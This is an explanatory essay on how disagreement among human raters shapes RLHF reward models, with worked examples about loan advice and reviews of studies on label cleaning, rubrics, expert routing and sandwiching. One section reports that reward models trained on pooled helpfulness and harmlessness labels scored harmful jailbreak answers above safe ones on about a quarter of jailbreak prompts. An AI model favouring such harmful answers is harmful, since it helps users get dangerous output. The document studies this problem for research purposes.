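If a developer trains a reward model on conflicting ratings without resolving the conflict first, the number of ratings on each side determines which output the model favors. Random rating errors weaken that preference but don't reverse it. If raters disagree because they apply two different standards, however, the preference can reverse depending on how many raters of each kind the developer hired.

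### Random error and clashing standards

Suppose the model writes two new replies to the man whose brother wants a loan. Reply A plainly advises him to refuse, and reply B sets out both sides and leaves the choice to him. If 90% of competent raters prefer A, the odds are nine to one, and the reward model learns to score A above B by the natural logarithm of nine, or 2.20 points.

Now suppose that raters click the wrong button on a fifth of their choices, whichever reply they prefer. A's share of recorded choices becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, and the gap shrinks to 1.05 points. A still leads, as it would at any rate of random error below one half.

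Suppose instead that the raters make no mistakes but apply different standards. Practitioners have seen many people give in to relatives, and 90% of practitioners prefer A, the plain advice. Theory-trained raters worry more about the man's right to decide for himself, and only 30% prefer A. The share of choices for A is then 0.9 times the proportion of raters who are practitioners plus 0.3 times the proportion who are theory-trained.

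| Raters | Choices for A | A's lead in score |
|---|---|---|
| Competent raters who agree on a standard | 90% | 2.20 |
| The same raters with a fifth of choices flipped at random | 74% | 1.05 |
| Half practitioners, half theory-trained | 60% | 0.41 |
| One practitioner in three | 50% | 0 |
| One practitioner in five | 42% | −0.32 |

The order of the replies switches when a third of the raters are practitioners. The replies and each group's opinions of them are the same in the last three rows, so the order depends on whom the developer hires. More precisely, it depends on each group's share of the comparisons, which may differ from its share of the staff. If the developer hires equal numbers from each group but the theory-trained raters work four times as fast, B ranks first.

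Collecting more ratings reduces random error but doesn't resolve a disagreement about standards. When raters share a standard and make no slips, a majority of five picks A 99% of the time. If a fifth of their choices are flipped, it takes 21 raters to match that rate. But when only one rater in five is a practitioner, paying for more raters makes the practitioners, who prefer A, more likely to be outvoted. A panel of five drawn at random from that pool picks B about 65% of the time, and a panel of 101 picks B about 95% of the time.

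As with Goldberg's psychologists, averaging doesn't remove mistakes that raters share. If rushed raters all lean towards the longer or more confident reply, that tendency acts like a second standard.

### Why the majority's favourite can lose

With more than two replies, something less obvious can happen. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model can't see. The rater's profession is an example, and so is her mood. They prove that when hidden context affects the choices, fitting the Bradley–Terry formula ranks replies by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory:

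Borda count of a reply = its average chance of winning against each of the other replies

A third reply, C, ignores the brother and offers general tips on budgeting. Suppose 60% of raters rank the replies A, B, C, and the other 40%, who dislike being told what to do, rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
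| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 | −1.24 |

Most raters rank A first, and 60% prefer it to B, but B has the higher average win rate and gets the higher score. The fitted scores wrongly imply that 58% of raters prefer B to A, because one number per reply can't reproduce all three pairwise results. Every rater puts B above C, and 40% put C above A, so the best fit scores B above A.

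Without C, A leads again by 0.41 points. A reply that almost nobody wants can therefore determine which of two serious replies ranks first. The ranking also depends on how often raters see each pair. In this example, A would rank first if the developer showed raters A against B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can give any reply any score. Real reward models are trained on a few replies to each prompt, usually with one or a few ratings per pair, and they use the same weights to score every reply. The theorem therefore describes a tendency in the training method but can't predict the ranking of any particular set of replies.

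Ranking B first isn't obviously wrong, since no rater puts it last. But Borda count gives raters a reason to lie. If more than a third of A's supporters claimed to prefer the budgeting tips to B, B's average would fall below 0.60 and A would rank first. A contractor who rates thousands of unrelated items has little to gain from this, but members of an affected group who care about one issue might have more.

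Borda count also ignores how much a choice matters to the person making it. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' ratings. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid scheme for poorer students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. If the information inconveniences each of the 80% who don't need it by one unit and benefits each of the others by 20 units, mentioning it does 3.2 units of good on average. But four in five choices favor leaving it out, so the reward model scores mentioning it 1.39 points lower than leaving it out.

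A practitioner who has seen a kind of advice ruin people is in the same position as the poorer students, because her choice counts no more than that of a colleague who slightly prefers the reply's tone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many a developer collects. Asking raters to score how strongly they prefer an answer would supply some of the missing information, but strict and lenient raters would use the scale differently, as the three psychiatrists did. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving more weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

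Their analysis also confirms that random error is comparatively harmless. If hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every reply, the reward model will, under mild conditions, rank replies by their average value. Differences between practitioners and theory-trained raters aren't noise of this kind, because they concern particular kinds of reply, such as blunt advice.

### Training on comparisons that split raters

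Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested whether developers can treat disagreement as a sign of bad data and train only on the comparisons that everyone agreed about. They drew four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each from an OpenAI dataset of Reddit post summaries, in which several people had judged some of the same pairs. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one covered the range of agreement in the data and one was a random sample. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter reward model on each.

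The model trained on ratings with a range of agreement predicted new choices best, and the one trained on ratings with the lowest agreement did worst. The researchers also compared each model's scores with experts' ratings of a separate set of news summaries.

| Training comparisons | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
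| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The figures are rank correlations. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that people agree most easily when one summary is obviously worse, so a model trained only on such pairs learns superficial differences. A model learns more from close pairs, which are harder to judge.

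This is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly thin. Gooding and Mansoor acknowledge that the random sample had nearly the same spread of agreement as the set chosen to cover the range, yet its correlation on factual consistency was almost twice as high. The spread of agreement can hardly explain that, so differences of this size may come from which comparisons happened to be in each set. The test comparisons were also a random sample, which favoured training sets that resembled one. The poor result for the lowest-agreement set is more convincing, because the model trained on it came last on all four qualities. One of the least agreed-upon pairs had 11 votes for each summary, so a label preferring either one carries almost no information about which is better.

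By 2024, researchers were asking whether a reward model gives similar scores to two answers when raters disagree about which is better. In theory it should, at least for pairs it was trained on. If the developer trains on every vote and four raters split evenly, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is zero. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this also holds for new pairs. They trained reward models on MultiPref and on HelpSteer2, a similar dataset from NVIDIA, once with the majority's choice as the label and once with every rater's vote.

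The reward models scored two answers almost as far apart when raters disagreed about which was better as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, where scores run from 1 to 5, a model trained on combined labels gave an average gap of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner and 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite answers. The gap was 0.86 on pairs that most raters called a tie.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated the chance that a disputed pair would have a smaller gap than an agreed one. Guessing would give 0.5. The ordinary reward models, including two leading ones from other teams, scored between 0.40 and 0.49, so if anything the gaps were slightly larger on disputed pairs. Training on every vote didn't help. On MultiPref, even where raters agreed, it lowered the average probability the model gave to their choice from 0.79 to 0.67. The training had apparently reduced the model's confidence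 in general without helping it predict which new pairs would be divisive.

Predicting a spread of scores for each answer worked better than predicting a single score. The chance rose to 0.62 on MultiPref and as high as 0.65 on HelpSteer2. On MultiPref, the new model predicted individual choices as accurately as the old one, but it still got the comparison wrong nearly four times in ten. Replacing the reward model with an LLM judge doesn't avoid the problem. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested named a winner about as often for disputed pairs in MultiPref (73.8%) as for agreed ones (73.1%).

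Later work has continued to try to preserve disagreement between raters. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) turns the votes on each pair of answers into a fraction, with a tie counting as half a vote for each side. For MultiPref, it pools the experts' votes with the crowdworkers'. If both experts choose one answer and both crowdworkers choose the other, the label is 0.5, the same as if each group were evenly split. The fraction therefore records how much people disagreed but not whether the disagreement was related to expertise.

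### Cleaning the data

Developers often try to remove bad labels before training. This works well for accidental errors, but a filter needs some way to tell a mistake from a hard case or a minority view. *PrefMoE* (2026) tested another team's filter for corrupted labels in simulated robot control, where raters compare clips of movement. When all the clips showed skilled movement, the filter discarded informative close comparisons, and performance fell on most of those tasks.

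Methods that work on artificial labels can also fail on labels from a real crowd. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which also concerns simulated control, mostly used labels computed from the true reward. With crowd labels, none of the methods tested learned the rewards well, and picking the most informative comparisons did no better than picking at random. The authors suspect that the crowd's labels contained several conflicting patterns of preference, but they didn't test this, and careless rating could look much the same.

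The largest cleaning effort with published results is *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Skywork AI. The team gathered 40 million comparisons from public datasets and used human checks, LLM judges and earlier reward models to select 26 million to keep. They then reversed the labels on discarded pairs and added those back, which raised their best model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

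That gain suggests that many of the discarded labels were wrong in a consistent direction, because reversing random labels would not have improved the model. People who checked a sample of the reversed pairs agreed with 92% of the reversals. This doesn't show that human raters are often systematically wrong, since almost all of the pairs included LLM-written text and LLMs also supplied many of the labels.

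Adding more public data did not help in the same way. Liu and colleagues also trained a separate reward model on each of 39 public datasets or mixtures, and another on all of them combined. The combined model averaged 68.9, while the best of the other 39 averaged 69.4. That half-point difference is too small to show that conflicts between the datasets did any harm.

Liu and colleagues observed informally that when they mixed pairs with opposite preferences in early experiments, the reward models tended to learn accidental features such as text format. Writing down beforehand what each comparison should reward helped avoid this. They give no figures and call these findings under-studied.

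Suppose practitioners favour plain advice by two points, theory-trained raters oppose it by two points, and both groups prefer bullet points by half a point. When two replies differ only in their advice, 88% of practitioners and 12% of theory-trained raters choose the plain one. In an equal mix of the two groups, the plain reply wins 50% of the time, so the reward model learns no preference about the advice. When two replies differ only in their bullet points, 62% of each group choose the one with bullet points, so the reward model learns the full half-point preference and scores replies on a feature that neither group cares much about.

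### Pooling two known standards

Mixing practitioners with theory-trained raters is hard to study because developers rarely record which type each rater was. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset comes closer to a controlled mixture. Raters chose the more helpful and honest answer in one part and the less harmful answer in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part separately and on both together.

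They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each test paired a harmful answer with a safe one. On ordinary prompts, they also measured how often each model picked the answer people had found more helpful.

| Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak (%) | Picked the more helpful answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4 | 72.6 |
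| Harmlessness | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Both, scored cautiously | 13.4 | 66.2 |

The pooled model falls between the other two on both measures, but it looks balanced only across many prompts. On each jailbreak, it scored either the harmful answer or the safe one higher, and it scored the harmful answer higher on a quarter of the jailbreaks.

For the last row, the researchers trained a model that predicts a spread of scores for each answer, then judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its spread. Without this rule, the same model scored the harmful answer higher 32.1% of the time, more often than the ordinary pooled model did, so the improvement came from the rule. Under the rule, an answer's score depends largely on whichever standard rates it lowest. That is sensible for dangerous requests, but if practitioners and theory-trained raters disagreed about blunt advice, the rule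 would favour replies that neither group strongly disliked.

The researchers could at least check their results against each standard separately, because the dataset recorded which instructions each rater had followed. If a counsellor and a philosopher read the same instructions but apply different standards, a developer can't separate their labels later without having recorded who gave each one.

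### What the trained system does with a compromise score

When raters prefer reply A by 60 to 40, a user might expect the finished chatbot to give plain advice 60% of the time. Usually it won't. If the reinforcement learning step runs to its mathematical end point,

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^(gap ÷ w)

where the gap is A's score minus B's and w is the weight on the penalty for drifting from the earlier model. Suppose the earlier model wrote A and B equally often. The table shows how often the trained model would write A when it writes one of the two.

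| Rater pool | Raters who prefer A | A's share with w = 1 | A's share with w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half practitioners | 60% | 60% | 98% |
| One practitioner in three | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One practitioner in five | 42% | 42% | 4% |

With a weight of 1, the chatbot's answers would match the split among raters. Developers usually choose a much smaller weight so that the reward model makes a real difference, and the chatbot then almost always gives the higher-scoring answer, even when the lead is small. Cutting the practitioners' share from a half to a fifth would mean that the chatbot almost never tells the man to refuse, where before it almost always did.

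A third reply can also win without being either group's favourite. Reply D, for example, might suggest that the man lend a small sum he could afford to lose. Suppose practitioners score A at 2, D at 1 and B at −2, while theory-trained raters score A at −2, D at 1 and B at 2. In an equal mix, raters would choose D over A about 61% of the time, and D over B just as often. With a weight of 0.1, the chatbot would write D about 98% of the time. The scores can't show whether D is good advice or a way of avoiding the question of whether he should lend at all.

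These figures follow from the formula, and nobody has measured them in a chatbot. Real training stops before the end point, and the reward model's mistakes may matter more than a lead of 0.41 points. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a chatbot on their reward models, so their warnings about one-sided answers or jailbreaks are inferences from the reward models' scores.

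Gooding and Mansoor used each of their reward models to train a small summarising model. The reward model trained on data with a range of rater agreement led to summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones, and the one trained on the lowest-agreement data led to the worst summaries. Liu and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different reward models. It averaged 33.2 on four benchmarks before reinforcement learning, 31.6 after training with one of their older reward models, and 40.9 after training with their best new one. The reward model clearly matters to the finished system, but these two differed in much more than how far their raters agreed.

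### Training on one group's ratings at a time

The most direct test would be to train two otherwise identical chatbots, one on specialists' ratings and the other on generalists' ratings of the same answers. No one seems to have published such an experiment, although several studies come close.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and fine-tuned language models on the preferences of different social groups. The resulting models behaved differently, which is empirical evidence that the choice of raters can affect the finished system. But the groups differed in characteristics such as gender and politics, and a difference between men's and women's ratings is little help in estimating how much cardiologists' ratings would differ from crowdworkers'.

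Reward models trained on ratings that follow different standards can reach very different judgments. Liu and colleagues compared models trained on different public datasets, testing each on choices made by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. The model trained on 100,000 earlier choices from that site agreed with the users 69.4% of the time. The model trained on HH-RLHF's harmlessness labels agreed only 41.9% of the time, which is worse than chance. The two datasets also contain different prompts and answers, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the raters' standards.

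*Learning from various labeling strategies for suicide-related messages on social media* (Liu, Homan and colleagues, 2017) compared expert and crowd labels within one project. Five crowdworkers labelled each of 2,000 tweets, and two experts, who also co-wrote the paper, relabelled the 1,585 on which the crowdworkers had not all agreed. The researchers then trained the same type of classifier on five versions of the labels. The classifier trained on tweets where either all five crowdworkers or both experts agreed scored best. However, the researchers scored each classifier on tweets from its own training set-up. The best-scoring classifier probably had the easiest test, because raters had agreed on its tweets, so the result doesn't show whose labels were better. Waseem's comparison of activists and crowdworkers had a similar flaw.

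Changing the rater may also have little effect. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) had four LLM judges label the same 2,400 answers to legal questions. The judges agreed poorly on whether an answer was faithful to its sources (kappa 0.38). But when the researchers built preference comparisons from the other judges' labels, only 1.2% of the pairs reversed direction. The researchers applied several criteria in a fixed order, and the judges almost never disagreed about whether the model had tried to answer, so disagreements about faithfulness often didn't change which answer was preferred. LLM judges may also have more habits in common than a philosopher and a counsellor do.

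MultiPref has most of the data needed for a proper test, because two experts and two crowdworkers judged every item. A developer could train one reward model on the experts' choices and another on the crowdworkers', use each to train a copy of the same chatbot, and ask new raters of both kinds to compare the two chatbots without knowing which was which. The developer would also need a third chatbot, trained the same way on the choices of different crowdworkers. If the two crowd-trained chatbots differed from each other as much as either differed from the expert-trained one, the experts' degrees would not explain the difference.

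## Ways to divide the rating between the groups

Until somebody runs that experiment, developers have to decide who rates what without knowing how much the choice matters. They can split the work between groups. Specialists can write the criteria that cheaper raters apply, or rate only the items that seem to need them. A language model can help the generalists or replace the specialists. All of these arrangements save money, but most fail when many raters make the same mistake.

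### One specialist or three generalists

Suppose a developer has $6,000 to label 1,000 pairs of replies to people whose relatives want money, and one reply in each pair is more manipulative. A specialist's rating costs $6 and a generalist's costs $2, roughly in proportion to their average pay. The specialist picks the right reply 90% of the time, and each generalist 75% of the time. For each pair, the developer can buy either one specialist's rating or a majority vote of three generalists.

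If the generalists make mistakes independently of one another, then

chance that a majority of three is right = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

where p is each generalist's accuracy. With p = 0.75 the answer is 84.4%, so the specialist is the better buy.

| Generalists per pair | Cost per pair | Majority right if mistakes are independent (%) | Majority right if they share a mistake (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
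| 3 | $6 | 84.4 | 79.1 |
| 5 | $10 | 89.6 | 79.8 |
| 7 | $14 | 92.9 | 80.0 |

For the last column, suppose that a fifth of the pairs contain a subtle guilt trip that every generalist mistakes for warmth. Each generalist is right on 93.75% of the other pairs, and so is still right 75% of the time overall. Extra votes can now raise the accuracy to at most 80%. Seven generalists would beat the specialist if their mistakes were independent, and would be worth hiring if specialists cost seven times as much, but no number of generalists who share this mistake can beat the specialist.

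Testing each rater's overall accuracy wouldn't distinguish the crowd with independent mistakes from the crowd with the shared mistake. Checking how often raters agree would wrongly favour the second crowd, because three of its generalists are unanimous on 86% of pairs, compared with 44% for three generalists whose mistakes are independent.

For an extra $600, the developer could find the problem by having a specialist rate 100 randomly chosen pairs. The specialist would disagree with about 29% of the unanimous verdicts from the crowd with the shared mistake, compared with 13% from the other crowd. Most of those disagreements would involve guilt trips, so someone who read them would probably notice the pattern.

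### Specialists write the rubric

A specialist can also write criteria once and leave other people, or a model, to apply them to thousands of outputs. OpenAI's HealthBench works this way. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 doctors across 60 countries helped develop it. Doctors wrote the criteria for judging a model's replies, and each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A language model decides which criteria each new reply meets, so nobody has to pay a doctor to read it. The points for those criteria add up to the reply's score.

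The doctors' criteria are of little use if the grading model misapplies them, so OpenAI compared the grader's decisions with doctors' decisions on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. It measured agreement with macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a grader can't score well by marking everything "met". Borgohain and Mariathas report that GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against the doctors. The doctors' scores against one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme.

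The model therefore agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with one another, which is a fairly weak standard given how often the doctors disagreed. A later check in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, was slightly less favourable. On 52 of the English cases, graders had agreement scores of 0.667 to 0.674, compared with 0.728 between doctors. Agreement was much higher in *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, where the judge model scored 0.844 against one group of doctors and 0.808 against another.

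Developers can also train on the scores. In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the simplest version of the reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls to avoid 0.9. A rubric for the loan might have one of each: the reply says the man is free to refuse, asks about repayment, is brief and doesn't use guilt. A reply that meets the first three criteria but uses guilt would score 2.0 / 2.9, or 0.69, which seems high for a manipulative reply. Gunjal and colleagues got better results overall when a judge model read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10.

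They also tested whether it matters who writes the rubric. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with several kinds of reward and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations kept out of training.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall score, with no rubric | 23.9 |
| Judge's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubrics written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0 |
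| Rubrics written by doctors | 34.8 |
| Rubrics written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9 |

The doctors' rubrics did no better than rubrics that a model derived from a good answer, though the gap of 1.1 points is too small to show that the model's rubrics were better. Gunjal and colleagues work for Scale AI, which sells expert annotation, so they had no obvious commercial reason to want this result. They also claim that even their weakest rubric method significantly beat comparison with a reference answer, but the table shows a lead of only 0.3 points.

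A specialist's most useful contribution may therefore be a good answer, which takes less work than a list of criteria. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) similarly found that model graders of exam questions were about as reliable with the official answer alone (0.888) as with the full rubric (0.880), although the marks rose by about 7% of the maximum. That comparison covers only five questions, and both results depend on having an answer that experts accept. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgmentBench* that nobody knows whether the finding holds in fields where experts dispute the reference answers. A counsellor and a philosopher might have such a dispute about the loan.

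Applying a rubric costs very little. In *Autorubric* (2026), researchers trained a model on prompts with an average of about seven expert-curated criteria each, and the judge model's decisions cost about $12 in total. The average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, though the researchers chose the best of ten checkpoints using the same prompts on which they report the scores. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes expert-written criteria working as rewards for models with up to 235 billion parameters.

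Most of the expense is in writing the rubrics. Autorubric's 402 prompts needed about 3,000 criteria, and Gunjal and colleagues found that one generic list for every prompt worked worse than a separate rubric for each. So a philosopher couldn't expect a single rubric for manipulation to cover every conversation.

Clear criteria don't guarantee consistent grading either. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes an ethics question with an explicit criterion that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden. One response directly violated this criterion by saying that overriding the refusal could be justified. Judge models gave very different rewards to violations like this.

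### What a rubric leaves out

A rubric can't transfer a skill that its author can't describe. The Chicago residents struggled to describe their skills when they helped train students, and lawyers may too. Yang and colleagues tested whether lawyers judge legal work better with a rubric or by choosing between two answers.

For each of 30 legal tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three levels of quality. It was instructed to make them excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, such as depth and precision. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers against a rubric or compared the same three in pairs. Legal experts wrote the rubrics, and other experts reviewed them. The 51 lawyers had between 3 and 35 years of experience.

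| Measure | Rubric scores | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-quality answer came out ahead (%, ties count half) | 54.2 | 66.9 |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Median time per judgement (minutes) | 4.7 | 1.9 |

The rank correlation for pairwise choices is so high because it pools about 17 choices for each pair of quality levels, which cancels out many individual mistakes. The rubrics often failed to separate the answers, giving both the same number of points in about three-quarters of comparisons on a single criterion.

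However, the better answers were usually longer, and the lawyers may have chosen the longer answer in each pair. Yang and colleagues rewrote some of the weaker answers to reverse which answer in the pair was longer, and asked returning lawyers to judge 300 of these pairs. They estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance. Without it, the lawyers would have picked the better answer about 56% of the time, hardly more often than the rubrics did. This may underestimate the lawyers, since a thorough legal answer often has to be long.

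The test also favors overall impressions. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, points out that the test's three levels differed in every respect at once. Real answers often differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are designed to detect that. Similarly, a rater forming an overall impression can easily miss a one-sentence guilt trip in an otherwise good reply, while a rater whose rubric lists guilt trips would know to look for it.

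Yang and colleagues suggest that pairwise choices may capture skills that lawyers recognise but can't list. If that were the main reason pairwise choices helped, the most senior lawyers should have gained the most from them, but they gained the least. Choosing between two answers may just be easier than scoring one.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much written criteria miss. They collected 2.8 million texts that people had already judged, for example by accepting a paper, giving a story a prize or voting for a joke. One model predicted those judgements from criteria that algorithms had found and put into words, while another could also learn directly from the texts. The difference in how well the two models predicted the judgements estimates the part of people's shared preferences that the criteria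 don't capture.

In code, mathematics, journalism and law, criteria captured at least 85% of the preference that the models could predict. In humour, creative writing and peer review, they captured between 61% and 85%. No expert wrote any of the criteria, so a good editor's criteria might have captured more. Spangher and colleagues do not claim that the remainder is tacit knowledge, since they could rule out only some other explanations.

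Expert selections, such as prizes, were the easiest to put into words, and public votes were the hardest. Someone worried about specialists' tacit skill might expect the opposite. If the pattern also holds for ratings of AI outputs, a rubric may replace specialists better than it replaces ordinary readers. Spangher and colleagues also found that the more a model emphasised written criteria, the less it captured the preferences those criteria didn't cover. A developer who trains on rubrics would be wise to keep some plain comparisons from specialists and users to check for this loss.

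### Sending each item to the right rater

A specialist can instead judge only the outputs that need her, for example those on which generalists disagree, much as Waseem suggested for tweets. With three generalists per pair, as in the budget example, this rule sends 56% of pairs to the specialist and raises accuracy from 84.4% to 92.8% when the generalists' mistakes are independent. When the generalists share a mistake, the rule sends her 14% of pairs and accuracy falls slightly, from 79.1% to 78.6%. She never sees the guilt trips, because the generalists are unanimous about them. On the pairs she does see, the generalists' majority vote is right more often than she is.

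Another approach is to choose the rater whose answer would reveal most about the reward. Researchers call this teacher selection. It uses the rationality coefficient β from the earlier discussion of rater skill, which is higher for raters who choose more reliably. For a single choice,

information about the gap = β² × P × (1 − P)

where the gap is the difference between two replies' scores and P is the chance that the rater picks the better one. Suppose the specialist has a β of 3 and each generalist has a β of 1.

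| True gap in score | Information from one specialist ($6) | Information from three generalists ($6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.31 |

The specialist is worth her fee when two replies are close in quality. When one reply is clearly better, the generalists' occasional mistakes reveal more about how much better it is than the specialist's ratings do, an effect that *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* describes. Since a rater's β can vary by subject, a developer might also send tax questions to an accountant instead of the counsellor.

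These calculations assume that everyone applies the same standard and that the developer knows each rater's β and roughly how close the replies are. In practice, the router (the program that assigns items) has to estimate these things. Predicting which cases will divide experts can be very hard. Borgohain and Mariathas used features such as length and wording to predict which HealthBench cases doctors would disagree about. Given one disputed case and one agreed case, their model ranked the disputed one higher only 58% of the time, and a version based on the meaning of the text did no better than chance. They also found no sign that doctors disagreed less within their own speciality, although they had to infer each doctor's speciality from the cases that doctor had rated. In Chicago, by contrast, a simple model had some success at predicting conflicts, perhaps because a visible hand sign is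 a useful clue.

### Does targeted feedback need experts?

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, report one of the largest savings from routing. Their method matched the quality of full human labelling with only 6% to 7% of the human work. It has five steps:

1. A language model labels every pair of answers, following a short description of the task and some examples.
2. The developer trains a reward model on those labels.
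3. The reward model scores the same pairs, which shows how strongly it agrees with each label.
4. The developer keeps the labels it strongly agrees with, reverses those it strongly disagrees with and sends people a selection of the doubtful ones.
5. The developer trains a new reward model on the corrected labels and repeats the process.

Companies that supply experts have used this result in their marketing. *RLHF Explained* (2025), a post by the developer-hiring platform Gun.io, says that the approach works "only if the annotators providing feedback are experts". Xu and colleagues' headline result doesn't support this, because it compares different amounts of human labelling rather than experts with other annotators. They tested the method on HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from crowdworkers, and on summaries of Reddit posts, which OpenAI's contractors had compared. Neither task requires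 a specialist. They don't specify expert annotators in their description of the method, although they mention that a company's own subject experts may be the only people allowed to see its data. Expert labels might well improve the method, but the study didn't test this.

RLTHF has the same weakness as sending split votes to a specialist. If the language model consistently labels guilt trips as warmth, the reward model will learn the same error and give the wrong labels high confidence, so few of them will be checked. Xu and colleagues do ask people to check a small sample of the confident labels, but it is less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 40 checks for 40,000 pairs. If 2% of the confident labels contained the error, even 40 random checks would miss it about 45% of the time, and finding one or two errors would probably not cause alarm.

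### Generalists with AI help

A developer can try to make generalists better at judging hard items instead of sending those items to specialists. In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test this, called sandwiching. Generalists use an AI system to help them judge outputs on a subject that specialists understand better. Researchers hide the specialists' answers until the end, then use them to measure how much the help improved the generalists' judgements. If a method works in this test, developers have some reason to try it on outputs that nobody can check.

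Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early version in 2022 with difficult multiple-choice questions. People who could discuss the questions with an unreliable chatbot did better than the chatbot alone and better than people without it. The result was encouraging, but these questions had an answer key, which makes them much easier to study than advice about a brother.

Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, discuss helping people rate summaries by splitting a long text among several raters, or by having a model explain technical terms or point out flaws in the summary. They note that a model that only finds flaws can only lower ratings, and suggest having a second model defend the summary.

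More recent evidence comes from weak models used in place of generalists. Gunjal and colleagues had judge models of different sizes score health answers that practitioners had approved and versions of those answers that the researchers had deliberately made worse. A rubric helped judges of every size prefer the approved answer, and helped the smallest most. Deliberate flaws are probably easier to detect than the mistakes models make on their own, so a rubric may help less in ordinary rating.

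The specialists' answers may be an unreliable standard too. Hagendorff and Fabi cite two projects on rating summaries in which researchers agreed with one another only 60% and 73% of the time. In the second project, discussion raised agreement to 95%, but Hagendorff and Fabi suspect that some of the increase came from a wish to conform. A generalist who agrees with one specialist 70% of the time may be doing as well as another specialist would.

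Giving every generalist the same assistant also makes their mistakes less independent. Suppose the assistant raises each generalist's accuracy from 75% to 80%, but only because they all follow its advice, even when it is wrong. A majority vote of three would then be right 80% of the time, compared with 84.4% for three unaided generalists who make mistakes independently, so the panel would get worse even though each rater improved. A sandwiching test that measures raters one at a time would miss this, so researchers should also compare the panel's verdicts with the specialists'. Collecting each rater's own judgement before she sees the assistant's would preserve the independent information.

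### Keeping each group's ratings apart

Hiring better raters doesn't resolve a disagreement about standards. In the earlier example, 90% of practitioners but only 30% of theory-trained raters preferred the plain advice to refuse, so the result depended on whom the developer hired. A developer can avoid this by recording who gave each rating, modelling the groups separately and deciding openly how much weight to give each.

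*Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) develops a version of this for tasks such as detecting toxic comments. The system learns to predict how individual raters would label a new item. The developer then specifies a jury, such as six practitioners and six theory-trained raters, and the system selects matching raters from the dataset, predicts their labels and combines them. The developer can change the jury without collecting new ratings, and anyone can see whose views counted.

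The developer also has to choose how to combine the groups' verdicts. Suppose practitioners have a weight of 30%. If the developer averages the groups' chances of choosing the plain advice, it gets 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 30%, or 48%, and narrowly loses. If the developer averages the score gaps instead, the plain advice wins by 0.07 points, because practitioners put it 2.20 points ahead and theory-trained raters put it 0.85 points behind. Averaging scores gives more influence to a group that is nearly unanimous.

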